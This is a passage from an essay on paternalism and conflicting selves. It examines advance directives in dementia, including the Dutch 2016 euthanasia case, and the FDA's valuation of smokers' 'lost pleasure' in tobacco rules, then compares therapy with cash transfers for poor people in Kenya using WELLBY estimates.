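Dworkin can accuse a doctor who gives Margo the antibiotics of ignoring how she wanted to live and caring only that she seems happy, while Dresser can accuse one who withholds them of ignoring the woman in front of him for the sake of a document she can no longer understand. Both accusations are fair. Telling the doctor to respect her way of living does not help, because her chosen aims and the standards by which she judged her life lie in the past, while her present habits and attachments centre on the magazines and the people she sees. The fisherman had his aims, standards, habits and attachments all at the same time. Cowart's view of his refusal stayed the same after he recovered, and Mr B's present wishes agreed with beliefs he had held for decades.

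The fact that Margo lived far longer without dementia than with it does not decide whether her earlier wishes should prevail. A man's forty years as a Catholic do not entitle anyone to give him the last rites after he has left the Church. Her loss of capacity does not settle the question either, since the dispute is about whether that loss gives her earlier wishes authority again. The English best-interests test leaves the question open.

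The decision to treat Margo should depend partly on what the treatment involves. A short course of antibiotics would give her more of a life she enjoys and burden her very little. Her present contentment is a much weaker reason for an operation followed by months of restraint, because she would not be content during that time. In both cases her directive is a reason against treatment, and a doctor who overrides it should admit doing so.

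### The Dutch case of 2016

In 2016, the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had also had dementia and spent twelve years with it in a nursing home. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. She definitely did not want to enter an institution for elderly people with dementia. In January 2015 she replaced the conditions about consciousness and living at home with "when I deem the time is right". She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request she would have changed her mind about if fully conscious.

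Taken literally, the 2015 wording would have made the directive useless once she could no longer judge when the time was right. Wijsbek and Nys attribute the wording to the policy of the Royal Dutch Medical Association, which then required patients to confirm their wish before euthanasia. Her geriatrician had told her about this requirement. The association reversed its position shortly before Arends acted.

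Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her expressed will. She was calm most mornings, but her main moods were anxiety, anger and despair, and at night she searched the corridors for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. The family, the treatment team and two independent doctors agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive applied. On the day itself, Arends did not tell her what was going to happen or ask for her consent.

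Prosecutors charged Arends, and in 2019 a district court in The Hague acquitted her, holding that she did not have to ask a patient without capacity to confirm an earlier request. In two related rulings on 21 April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and held that a doctor may comply with a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. Alzheimer Europe's *Scope of euthanasia expanded in Dutch law* notes that the patient must have made the request while she could still express her will, and that her suffering must be unbearable and endless. *Hoge Raad spreekt zich uit* (2020), a summary by the Dutch law firm VBK, adds that a doctor may have to conclude that the patient's actual condition is not the one she foresaw in her request.

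The regional committees that review every Dutch case of euthanasia (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) then changed their code. Under their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a doctor may treat a patient's written directive as her request once she can no longer express her will. In November 2020, NRC reported in *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* that the directive would remain valid even if the patient no longer knew what she was saying.

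Critics attacked both the rulings and the new code. In *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw*, Eijk asked on behalf of the Dutch bishops whether a declaration signed years earlier still expressed the patient's actual will. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Bisschop of the SGP party complained that other people were deciding for vulnerable patients who could not make clear whether they wanted to die. Even Wijsbek and Nys, who support the verdict, sympathise with people who find it reprehensible to kill a fully conscious person who does not know what is about to happen.

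Mrs Cornel's case is a poor test of Dworkin's theory, because her directive and her suffering both supported what Arends did. Margo's directive and her contentment support opposite decisions. Wijsbek and Nys say Margo's doctor faces a painful dilemma, but they distinguish between killing a patient and letting her die. No patient has a right to be killed by a doctor, so refusing such a request does not violate her autonomy. They think it always violates a patient's autonomy to treat her against her will.

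The Netherlands requires unbearable suffering for euthanasia, which would seem to protect Margo whatever she had written. But NRC's *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patient* (2020), a defence of the ruling, argues that someone who does not want to depend on others may find dependence itself unbearable, and that we should respect this. If a doctor could apply that standard to a patient who no longer holds it, Margo could be judged to be suffering unbearably because of her old values, and the requirement would no longer protect her.

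### Citing whichever period suits the helper

Reversing the patient's wishes is one way to test whether a helper is choosing the period of a patient's life that fits his conclusion. Suppose a man who thought of himself as a fighter signed a directive asking for every possible treatment, whatever happened to him. He now has dementia, is frightened in hospital and resists treatment every day.

| What the helper goes by | Margo, who refused treatment and is now content | The fighter, who asked for treatment and is now distressed |
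|---|---|---|
| The directive | Withhold | Treat |
| The patient's present interests | Treat | Withhold |
| Whatever supports treatment | Treat, citing her contentment | Treat, citing his directive |
| Whatever supports stopping | Withhold, citing her directive | Withhold, citing his distress |

Dworkin can accept the first row, since he thought it could be better for a lifelong fighter to resist death to the end, even when unconscious. Dresser's emphasis on present interests supports the second. A doctor who treats both patients may be acting consistently, on the belief that doctors should always prolong life. If so, he should give that belief as his reason, rather than Margo's smile or the fighter's signature.

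The same test applies to what patients say. Someone who cites Mrs Cornel's twenty daily remarks about wanting to die, but dismisses her answer to Arends that euthanasia would be going too far, needs a reason for treating them differently. So does a critic who quotes only her answer. Wijsbek and Nys avoid the problem by relying on neither, because they think she could not understand what euthanasia meant.

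Appeals to a patient's life as a whole can also be abused. Dworkin imagined a patient with dementia who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family. He asked whether getting that care is in the patient's interests, if we think people lead better lives when they are not a burden. This argument appeals to the patient's own values if he once said so himself, but if only his relatives think so, they are using their own idea of a good life to avoid the work of caring for him.

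## Smokers, lost pleasure and the long-run self

Margo's wishes changed over several years of dementia, but a smoker's can change overnight. Suppose a 45-year-old bus driver goes to bed intending to quit smoking and lights a cigarette the next morning. An official who wants to make smoking harder can say he is helping her do what she planned, while a tobacco company can answer that her behaviour shows what she really wants. In the United States, the dispute became partly about arithmetic, because officials who propose a tobacco rule have to estimate what smokers would lose by it as well as what they would gain.

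### The discount for lost pleasure

An executive order of 1993 requires federal agencies to set out the benefits and costs of any rule with large economic effects. The main benefit of a rule that reduces smoking is longer, healthier lives. But smokers who stop give up something they were willing to pay for. If a smoker would pay up to $12 for a pack that costs $8, economists call the $4 difference her consumer surplus, and she loses it if the rule makes her stop. In arguments about tobacco, this loss is called "lost pleasure".

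*Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) traces the several ways the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has valued smokers' lost pleasure. When the agency tried to restrict sales to minors in 1995, it left lost pleasure out of its analysis because adults would still be free to smoke. In November 2010 it proposed graphic warning labels, which would affect adults too, and halved its estimate of smokers' health gains to account for lost pleasure. It credited the 50% figure to the economist David Cutler. Health charities complained that it gave no citation, and an economist hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary.

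The 50% discount comes from the FDA's proposed rule on warning labels, *Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2010), though critics often attribute it to the final rule. The final rule, *Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2011), used a range from 10% to 93%. In April 2014 the FDA proposed to extend its authority to cigars and e-cigarettes. Levy and colleagues give the discount in that analysis as 67% to 84%, a range that includes the 70% critics cite. Song, Brown and Glantz (2014), in *Comment on the Inappropriate Application of a Consumer Surplus Discount*, found the 70% in the FDA's analysis, expressed as a "welfare gain ratio" of 30%.

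The choice of discount can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose a rule brings smokers health gains worth 100 and has other costs of 40:

| Discount for lost pleasure | Where the FDA used it | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | +60 |
| 10% | Final label rule, 2011 (lowest) | +50 |
| 50% | Proposed label rule, 2010 | +10 |
| 70% | Proposed rule on cigars and e-cigarettes, 2014 | −10 |
| 93% | Final label rule, 2011 (highest) | −33 |

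The rule passes at any discount below 60%. In 2011 it nearly failed under a second method, in which the FDA estimated smokers' net gain from what they would pay for help with quitting. The benefits estimated this way were lower than the agency's upper estimate of the rule's costs.

An appeals court threw out the labels in August 2012. The court held that the FDA had not shown that the labels would reduce smoking at all, so it never considered what smokers would lose by stopping.

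### The case for leaving it out

Nine economists, including Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner, attacked the discount in a comment on the 2014 proposal. Myers (2014), in *Top Economists Tell FDA Its Cost-Benefit Analyses of Tobacco Rules*, summarises the comment for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, of which he was president. The economists argued that consumer surplus measures a benefit only when buyers are informed and rational. They said that most smokers start as children who do not understand how addictive nicotine is, and that as adults most wish they had never started and smoke largely to avoid withdrawal. They concluded that the FDA should exclude "nearly all" of the lost pleasure. In a commentary the next year, Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner said that the lost pleasure should not count as a cost at all. Chaloupka had earlier suggested a ceiling of 10%.

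The FDA had cited Gruber's own research to support the discount, and he told Reuters that this was "really a misapplication of my work". Song and colleagues also found the FDA's 2014 rule inconsistent, because its text described evidence that teenagers cannot properly weigh the risks of smoking and expect to stop before it harms them, while its economic analysis treated smokers as people who had weighed those risks.

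The argument about childhood is strongest for people who have not started smoking. Cutler and three colleagues argued in 2015 that if a rule deters someone from smoking, she loses nothing, because she never develops a taste for it and gets as much satisfaction from other things. This is plausible for cigarettes, but the same reasoning would show that a child loses nothing if she never hears music. We accept it for cigarettes because so many people who acquire the taste wish they hadn't, and because smoking kills so many of them.

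For people who already smoke, the argument about withdrawal shows less than the nine economists claimed. If the driver smokes mainly to relieve a craving, the relief is still worth something to her while the craving lasts. A rule that makes her quit would put her through some miserable weeks. An analysis should count those weeks as a loss, but it should not count decades of lost enjoyment.

Myers also objects that, under the FDA's method, the more a policy reduces smoking, the higher its cost in lost pleasure. He calls this an upside-down world, but the same is true of any policy that takes away something people want. The result would be absurd only if smokers got nothing out of smoking, which is the point in dispute.

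### The case for counting it

Three government economists, Elizabeth Ashley, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty, argued on the other side that market demand still contains information about what smokers value. Song and colleagues suspect that the 70% came from the three economists' analysis, which put the reduction at two thirds or more. W. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies paid for his comment but not for his research, pointed to evidence that smokers know the health risks and may even overestimate them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the FDA from the opposite direction to the health charities. Its reviewers thought the agency had written its analysis of the labels to hide how much surplus smokers would lose.

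This position rests on the model of rational addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. In the model, smoking today increases the pleasure of smoking tomorrow, and the smoker takes this into account along with the damage to her health. The amount she is willing to pay for a pack therefore already reflects the harm. If the model is right, counting her health gains separately and then looking for an offset is a mistake, and no tax can make her better off.

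Two economists, Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos, showed in 1995 how rational people could come to regret smoking, even though regret looks like a decisive objection to this model. People differ in how easily they become addicted, and they find out only by trying. Suppose that smoking for a while is worth 10 to everyone who tries it, and that addiction does 40 worth of harm to the one person in five who becomes addicted. The expected value is 10 − 8 = +2, so trying is a reasonable bet, although everyone who becomes addicted will regret it. A survey of current smokers reaches mostly people who became addicted, because the others found it easy to stop. A high rate of regret among smokers therefore cannot show by itself that they chose badly.

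This describes an informed adult placing a bet, but according to Song and colleagues, smokers start at an average age of 15.9, and 88% start before they are 18. Levy and colleagues think that most consumers know the health risks but may underestimate how hard it is to quit. Someone placing this bet would need to judge that difficulty correctly.

### Smokers who are partly mistaken

Levy and colleagues reject both the demand to ignore lost pleasure and the practice of estimating health gains first and then subtracting a percentage for it. They argue that if smokers are not fully rational, economists should work out how to measure such people's welfare rather than give up and maximise health. They propose a method from environmental economics, in which the analyst estimates how much the driver would smoke if she were informed and rational, and values every change by the preferences she would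 have then.

Suppose she ignores $4 of harm to herself in each pack, and that each extra dollar of tax makes her buy ten fewer packs a year. Leave aside the tax she pays, which the government could return to her. For a straight-line demand curve, Levy and colleagues' formulas give:

| Tax per pack | Health gain | Net gain to her | Lost pleasure as a share of health gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $40 | $35 | 12.5% |
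| $4 | $160 | $80 | 50% |
| $8 | $320 | $0 | 100% |
| $10 | $400 | −$100 | 125% |

The first packs the smoker gives up are those she hardly cared about, so she loses little. As the tax rises, she gives up cigarettes she would really miss. The best tax is $4, which exactly cancels the harm she ignores. At that tax, the discount for lost pleasure is 50%, the FDA's original figure. The right discount would be different for a larger or smaller intervention, so no single percentage can suit every rule.

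Proponents of the method admit that it is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what the driver would want if she were rational. Some researchers use other people as a guide. In 2015, Cutler and his colleagues assumed that smokers who did not light up within half an hour of waking were likely to be rational, as were college graduates aged 30 to 45. They used the discomfort of withdrawal as a stand-in for lost pleasure and concluded that the discount should be about 5% for most rules. Jin and colleagues, in the same year, put it at about 94% for past anti-smoking policies and 33% for hypothetical future ones. Estimates in the studies that the FDA has reviewed range from 5% to 99%, so an official who wanted a particular answer could find a published figure to support it.

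### What the agency did later

Since 2014 the FDA has mostly avoided choosing a figure. For the final rule on cigars and e-cigarettes, issued in May 2016, it calculated how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, but did not estimate the benefits. It did much the same for new warning labels in *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), which estimates that the labels' benefits would equal their costs if the information on each pack were worth about one cent. For the proposed ban on flavoured cigars, the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Characterizing Flavors in Cigars* lists changes in consumer surplus among the costs but does not quantify them.

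On 16 January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes and some other burned tobacco products to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco (CAsToR, 2025), to make them minimally addictive or nonaddictive. The FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* puts its main estimate of the benefits at $30.6 trillion over 40 years. It estimates the cost of withdrawal symptoms among people who quit all nicotine at $1.4 billion, and the cost of the time smokers would spend looking for substitutes at a similar amount. But it does not estimate lost pleasure, or whether smokers would gain or lose on balance, because the uncertainty is too great.

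The agency is confident that no reasonable figure for smokers' lost pleasure would change its conclusion. It expects about $1.7 trillion of the benefit to come from preventing deaths due to other people's smoke, so even a 100% discount on smokers' own health gains would leave a very large benefit. This is a much better reason for leaving the figure out than the difficulty of estimating it. The conclusion would be in danger only if smokers were close to fully rational, because their lost pleasure would then exceed their health gains, and an excess of around 6% would cancel the $1.7 trillion.

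### The evening plan and the morning cigarette

Gruber had objected to the FDA's use of his work because, in the model he built with Botond Kőszegi, smokers overvalue the present, which economists call present bias. Suppose the driver gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. A cigarette brings her 10 units of pleasure when she smokes it and 15 units of harm afterwards. In the morning she values it at 10 − (0.5 × 15) = +2.5, and smokes it. The evening before, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she values it at (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 15) = −2.5, and plans not to smoke it.

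Caring little about the future does not by itself cause this reversal. A colleague who halves the value of everything for each period she has to wait would also arrive at +2.5 in the morning. The evening before, the pleasure is one period away and the harm two, so she would get 5 − 3.75 = +1.25 and plan to smoke. She would do herself as much harm as the driver does, but her evening plan would match her morning choice.

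Gruber and Kőszegi measured a smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, which for the driver means the evening's judgement. There are good reasons for this. In the evening she compares the pleasure and the harm without favouring either because it is closer in time. She would also have made the same judgement on any earlier evening. Some smokers even act on such judgements. Song and colleagues mention people who announce that they are quitting, or make a pact with other smokers, to make it more embarrassing to carry on.

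The economist B. Douglas Bernheim has argued that distance can distort judgement too. In the evening the driver may think of smoking in the abstract, as a bad habit, and not properly appreciate until morning how much a quiet cigarette means to her before a ten-hour shift. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose that when someone's choices conflict, we should treat neither option as better for her unless we have separate evidence that one of the choices was a mistake. They thought such evidence existed for some addictive behaviour. In their 2004 model, cues around people can push them into a "hot" state in which they take a drug by mistake, and what they prefer when calm is the standard for what is good for them. Bernheim therefore has a reason to side with the driver's evening plan if the smell of someone else's smoke sets off her craving, but not merely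 because she changed her mind overnight.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that consistency gives no reason to prefer the patient choice. The driver would be consistent if she kept to her evening plan, but also if she planned to smoke and did. Economists who favour the patient choice are therefore adding their own value judgement. Rizzo and Whitman also argue that officials lack the knowledge to correct people's biases, partly because people already correct them in ways nobody measures. Suppose the driver allows herself to smoke only at work, and this rule has reduced the harm she ignores from $4 a pack to $1. On the same assumptions as before, the $4 tax that would have brought her a net gain of $80 would now leave her $40 worse off.

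The objection about consistency succeeds against anyone who relies on the formula alone. It is weaker against someone who can point to the pacts, to later regret and to how withdrawal affects a person's attention at seven in the morning. But that evidence is patchy: Levy and colleagues find plenty of research showing that people in general are inconsistent over time, but little about smokers in particular, and no test that clearly separates rational smokers from irrational ones. An official who taxes both women for the sake of their long-run selves therefore cannot tell the driver's case from her colleague's.

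Researchers can avoid the problem by asking smokers how they feel. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that cigarette taxes raised the self-reported well-being of smokers, but not of non-smokers. We would expect this if taxes help people do something they have been failing to do. But average well-being could rise even if many smokers resent the tax and are no happier for it.

### Better off by whose judgement

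Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The driver judges differently in the evening, in the morning and after ten years of coughing, and this standard does not specify which judgement to use, though it seems to protect her from officials who think they know best. Thaler and Sunstein go by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control.

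In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise behavioural economists for picturing a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent is supposed to have consistent preferences, which the shell distorts, and the economist's task is to remove the distortion and find out what the agent wants. But psychologists study the shell and have not found any such agent. Thaler and Sunstein use the example of a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at the front. Infante and his colleagues ask us to imagine a customer there who reasons perfectly but has ordinary feelings. If the sight of cake makes him want it, he wants it more when it is at the front, and he has made no error of reasoning that we could correct to find out what he "really" prefers.

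Even with unlimited attention and information, the driver might want the cigarette more in the morning than in the evening. Giving her complete self-control would settle the matter only if we had already decided that the evening plan was hers and the morning craving was interfering with it.

Sunstein answered a similar criticism by Sugden in "Better Off, as Judged by Themselves". He separates cases where people already have clear preferences, as when a driver uses satellite navigation to reach an address she has chosen, from cases where people agree they have a self-control problem. He admits that the "as judged by themselves" standard gives no single answer when people would be content with several outcomes, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

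This reply is fair, but it covers only some cases. If the driver tells her doctor that she wants to stop and asks for help, he needs no theory about an agent inside her, because she has told him which of her wishes she wants to act on. He needs such a theory if he infers from her age, her smoking and a model of present bias that she must want to stop. Many public policies rely on this kind of inference, since a tax applies to people whether or not they have asked for help.

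### Berlin's warning about the real self

Isaiah Berlin had described where such reasoning can lead in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in 1958. People often speak of being masters of themselves, and so divide themselves into a higher self that reasons and a lower self whose passions it must control. Someone who claims to speak for the higher self, and identifies it with a church, a class or the state, can then ignore what people actually want and coerce them in the name of their "real" selves, confident that they would agree if they were wiser.

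Berlin allowed that forcing people to do what is good for them may sometimes be justified. He objected to the further claim that, because their real selves have already willed it, they are not being coerced at all. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

The political theorists he criticised could attribute almost anything to the real self, because nobody could check. By contrast, in Gruber and Kőszegi's case for a cigarette tax, the long-run self's preferences match what the smoker would choose a little earlier, and we can check them by asking her the evening before. A smoker who has never wanted to stop has no such self, and an economist who follows the model has to say so.

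The safeguard disappears when economists infer a person's rational demand from other people's behavior. If they estimate what a 60-year-old cleaner would want from how much college graduates in their thirties smoke, they model her rational self on people with a different education, income and working day. She may have good reasons to smoke more than those graduates do. Levy and colleagues raise the more technical concern that age and education can go with differences in patience as well as in bias. But Berlin's complaint fits this method closely, because the analyst would be claiming that she wants what someone else wants.

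### Banning cigarettes

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the American philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should ban cigarettes because people reason badly about how to reach their own goals. She defends coercion openly, so Berlin could not accuse her of disguising it. Smokers generally want long and healthy lives, but they smoke because they are addicted, underestimate distant harms and think the worst will happen to other people. Conly thinks nudges are too weak because they leave people free to make the same mistake.

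She sets four conditions for a coercive law. It must prevent something that really conflicts with people's long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no milder measure can be as efficient. She does not want governments to tell people what to value, so she is a weak paternalist in Gerald Dworkin's sense. But she would override choices that a soft paternalist would count as voluntary enough to respect.

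Surveys support her claim about smokers' aims. The FDA cites two large American ones:

| Share of adult smokers who | 2022 survey | 2018–2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to quit | 67.7% | 76.6% |
| Tried to quit in the past year | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Succeeded | 8.8% | 7.5% |

In a study by Pechacek and colleagues, more than 80% of current smokers reported high or very high discontent, a measure that combined regret about starting, feeling addicted and being unable to quit. Two thirds of smokers want to stop, and fewer than one in ten manage it each year. If that were true of any other product, hardly anyone would describe people's purchases as evidence of what they valued.

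But a smoker who wants to quit may not want others to make her quit. She may want to try again in the spring, or to do it with her husband. In a 1999 model by Steven Suranovic and two colleagues, some smokers would be better off if they had never started, but quitting would now be so unpleasant that they reasonably carry on. A ban would force them to go through that. Their regret is a good argument for keeping cigarettes away from their children and for better treatment to help them quit, but a weaker one for taking away their own cigarettes.

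In the same surveys, between a quarter and a third of smokers did not say they wanted to quit. Some may have given up hope of quitting, but others like smoking and accept the risk. An 80-year-old widower who has smoked a pipe in the garden every evening for fifty years would gain little health from a ban and would lose a part of the day that he values. He is in much the same position as the fisherman. Conly can reply that a law has to apply to everyone and that most people would gain. That may justify the ban as a policy, but the government could not honestly tell the widower that it was for his own good.

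According to the Food and Drug Law Institute, the US Tobacco Control Act does not allow the FDA to ban all cigarettes, and a limit on nicotine is probably the most effective measure legally open to it. In September 2025 the Small Business Administration's advocacy office asked the agency to withdraw the proposed limit. The office's *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA’s Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) cites harm to farmers, manufacturers and shops as the reason, and does not mention what smokers would lose.

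A nicotine limit would interfere less than Conly's ban, because people could still smoke, or get their nicotine from e-cigarettes or patches. It could also produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. If the driver still wanted a cigarette with her coffee after a year of smoking low-nicotine cigarettes, there would be better evidence than there is now that she enjoys smoking. The FDA warns that this evidence would be ambiguous at first, since the taste and feel of smoke can keep relieving cravings after the nicotine is gone. If she quit, it might be because she was no longer addicted, or because she had liked the nicotine itself.

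## Therapy or cash for people in poverty

A donor in Chicago who wants to help poor people in rural Kenya will probably never meet them. She can pay for group therapy for people with depression, send cash, or fund a health programme that prevents children's deaths. Which option is best depends on how she measures the benefit.

Suppose one of the people she might help is Grace, a 38-year-old widow who is depressed, sleeps under a leaking roof and owes two terms of school fees for her daughter. If anyone asked Grace what mattered most to her, she would say the fees.

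### Counting benefits in WELLBYs

The Happier Lives Institute evaluates charities by how much happier they make people. It measures this in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0–10 scale of wellbeing, usually life satisfaction, for one year. If Grace's rating rises from 4 to 5 and stays there for two years, she gains 2 WELLBYs.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* gives these estimates for StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy, and GiveDirectly, which sends poor people $1,000 each:

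| | StrongMinds | GiveDirectly |
|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs per person helped | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Cost per person | $45 | $1,221 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 donated | 40 | 7.6 |

Cash does about five times as much good as therapy for each person who receives it. Therapy does about five times as much good per dollar only because $1,221 would pay to treat 27 people. By these figures, the donor would be wrong to tell Grace that therapy would be better for her than $1,000. The donor could truthfully say that therapy would give 27 people 49 WELLBYs between them, while the cash would give Grace about 9. That is a good reason to fund therapy, but it concerns the good of the other 26 people rather than Grace's.

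For Grace, therapy looks better only when we compare it with giving her the $45 it costs. That sum would bring her about a third of a WELLBY, if small transfers did as much good per dollar as large ones. The institute acknowledges that even this comparison mixes two groups, because its therapy estimate covers people with depression and its cash estimate covers poor people in general.

The estimate for therapy has also changed a great deal. In March 2023 GiveWell, another charity evaluator, published a critique of the institute's work on StrongMinds. Joel McGuire, a researcher at the institute, set out both sides' figures in his reply. We can work out roughly what each side took the cost to be by dividing one figure by the other:

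| Estimate for StrongMinds | WELLBYs per person | Implied cost per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2023 | 10.5 | $169 | 62 |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 1.8 | $106 | 17 |
| Happier Lives Institute, since November 2024 | 1.8 | $45 | 40 |

The Happier Lives Institute's current estimate of the benefit per person is the same as GiveWell's was, and about a sixth of its own earlier one. Its estimate of cost-effectiveness fell by only about a third, according to an update to its *Response to GiveWell’s assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), because the cost per person fell too. The remaining gap between the two evaluators therefore seems to be mostly about cost, and it may have narrowed since 2023. The evidence is still thin, and the institute itself rates its quality as low to moderate. *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, a post on the Effective Altruism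 Forum, complains that the charity said in 2017 that it would keep following up its patients, but provided no such analysis beyond its first two phases.

GiveWell's best guess was that StrongMinds did about a quarter as much good per dollar as the programmes it would otherwise fund, though it thought a wide range of figures possible. Comparing therapy with a programme that saves lives also requires choosing a zero point, the rating at which a year of life is no better than no life at all. The definition of a WELLBY does not set one. Suppose it costs $5,000 to prevent a child's death, and the child then lives for 50 years at a rating of 4. If the zero point is 0, the child gains 200 WELLBYs, or 40 per $1,000, the same as therapy. If it is 2, saving the child does half as much good as therapy. A donor who prefers one of these programmes can make it rank first by moving the zero point.

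The scale can also miss benefits to people who have adapted to their condition. The institute's chapter in the World Happiness Report (2025) uses WELLBYs to compare charities, and its current list gives Guide Dogs UK only 0.02 per $1,000. Guide dogs are expensive, which must explain much of the low figure. But a blind man who is used to staying indoors may rate his life about as highly as his neighbours do and still badly want to go out alone. Similarly, colostomy patients in good spirits would have given up months of life to be rid of the bag.

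### A trial of both in Kenya

In *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program*, Johannes Haushofer, Robert Mudida and Jeremy Shapiro randomly assigned 5,756 people in rural Kenya to receive cash, a five-week course of psychotherapy, both or neither. The study took place in Nakuru County in 2016–2019, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Cash Transfers and Psychotherapy on Well-being in Kenya*. The cash transfer was $485 with no conditions attached, or about 20 months of one person's consumption according to the World Bank's *Maybe money can buy happiness*.

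A year later, the people who had received cash consumed more, owned more, had higher revenue and reported better psychological well-being than those who had received nothing. Therapy had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, even among people who started with poor mental health. Those who received both did about as well as those who received only cash.

This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends therapy because it is cheap, since even a cheap treatment wastes money if it does nothing. But the programme was not the one StrongMinds runs. The researchers chose people because they were poor, judging by how their houses were built, not because they were depressed. They also measured the effects after a year, when an early benefit might have faded. The result for people with poor mental health is harder to dismiss, although it is less precise because the group was smaller. The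 trial suggests that, for someone like Grace, money could pay the school fees and also improve her mood.

### How people in Ghana and Kenya weigh lives against income

According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would trade off such benefits. GiveWell therefore funded IDinsight, a research organisation, to run a survey. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the answers of 1,820 poor adults in two regions of each country. Their households consumed an average of about $750 worth of goods per person a year, adjusted for local prices. Fewer than half of the respondents could read and write.

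Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would prevent 5 of those deaths. Respondents said they would pay an average of $393, in instalments if they liked, to reduce their own risk by this much. Dividing $393 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives a value of a statistical life of about $78,600. A standard method of extrapolating from American figures gives only about $14,000 for people this poor, so officials who rely on it may greatly undervalue health programmes.

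However, nobody paid anything, and the calculation assumes that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. Respondents offered $452 if they first heard about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 and $668 if they first heard about 10 in 1,000, but the assumption implies $905 for the larger reduction. These figures already exclude the 37% who failed a check of their understanding. Many respondents also had trouble telling 10 in 1,000 from 10 in 10,000, though this mistake is common among educated people too.

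In another part of the survey, respondents imagined choosing for their community between programmes that saved more young children and programmes that gave cash to more households. Redfern and colleagues estimate from these choices that respondents valued saving one child under five as much as giving $1,000 to each of 91 households. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 178 households. More than a third of respondents never chose the cash, even when it would go to 10,000 households. Some of them doubted that the money would be handed out or spent properly, so their answers partly reflected how well they expected cash programmes to work.

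Taken at face value, the central estimate is too high for the WELLBY scale. At 9.2 WELLBYs per transfer, 91 transfers are worth about 840 WELLBYs, whereas a child who lived another 60 years at a perfect 10 would gain only 600. The lower end of the interval would fit easily, but the mismatch suggests that respondents may have cared about saving children for reasons that a sum of life satisfaction leaves out.

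They also cared much more about saving the young. In choices between age groups, they valued the life of someone aged 5 to 18 at 0.79 times that of a child under five, and the life of someone aged 19 to 40 at only 0.11 times. The value for people over 40 was below zero. The researchers do not take this literally, since nobody they interviewed argued that saving older people was bad. Still, a donor who followed these averages would be deferring to the community rather than to each person in it, and would do very little for a woman of 60, who might have answered differently.

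IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) notes that the preference for saving children under five contradicted GiveWell's median figure. GiveWell used the survey to inform its recommendations that year, according to IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions*. GiveWell's staff could choose how much weight to give each method and each earlier study. Someone has to make that choice when methods disagree this much, but it also lets staff favour the answer they expected.

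### Offering people the choice

Neither study shows which people would choose if they were offered either cash or a service. Haushofer and his colleagues assigned people at random. In IDinsight's survey questions about cash, people made hypothetical choices between cash and saving lives on behalf of a whole community. A simple test would be to let Grace choose between a course of therapy and the $45 it costs.

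If Grace took the money, the Happier Lives Institute could respond with its argument that people have imperfect information, that stigma may put them off therapy, and that therapy may help them more than they expect. This is plausible for someone with depression, which tends to make people expect little of anything. But if the donor can explain away every refusal like this, no choice Grace makes will count against therapy, so the donor should decide in advance what would change her own mind.

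The institute also holds that happiness is what ultimately matters, and that autonomy matters because it contributes to happiness. A donor who funds therapy on this view does not treat Grace as badly as the daughter treated the fisherman. The donor takes nothing away from Grace, who can skip the group meetings, so she does not meet Gerald Dworkin's first condition for paternalism. But the donor can still be wrong to say that she is giving Grace what is best for her.

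### Going by the recipients' own values

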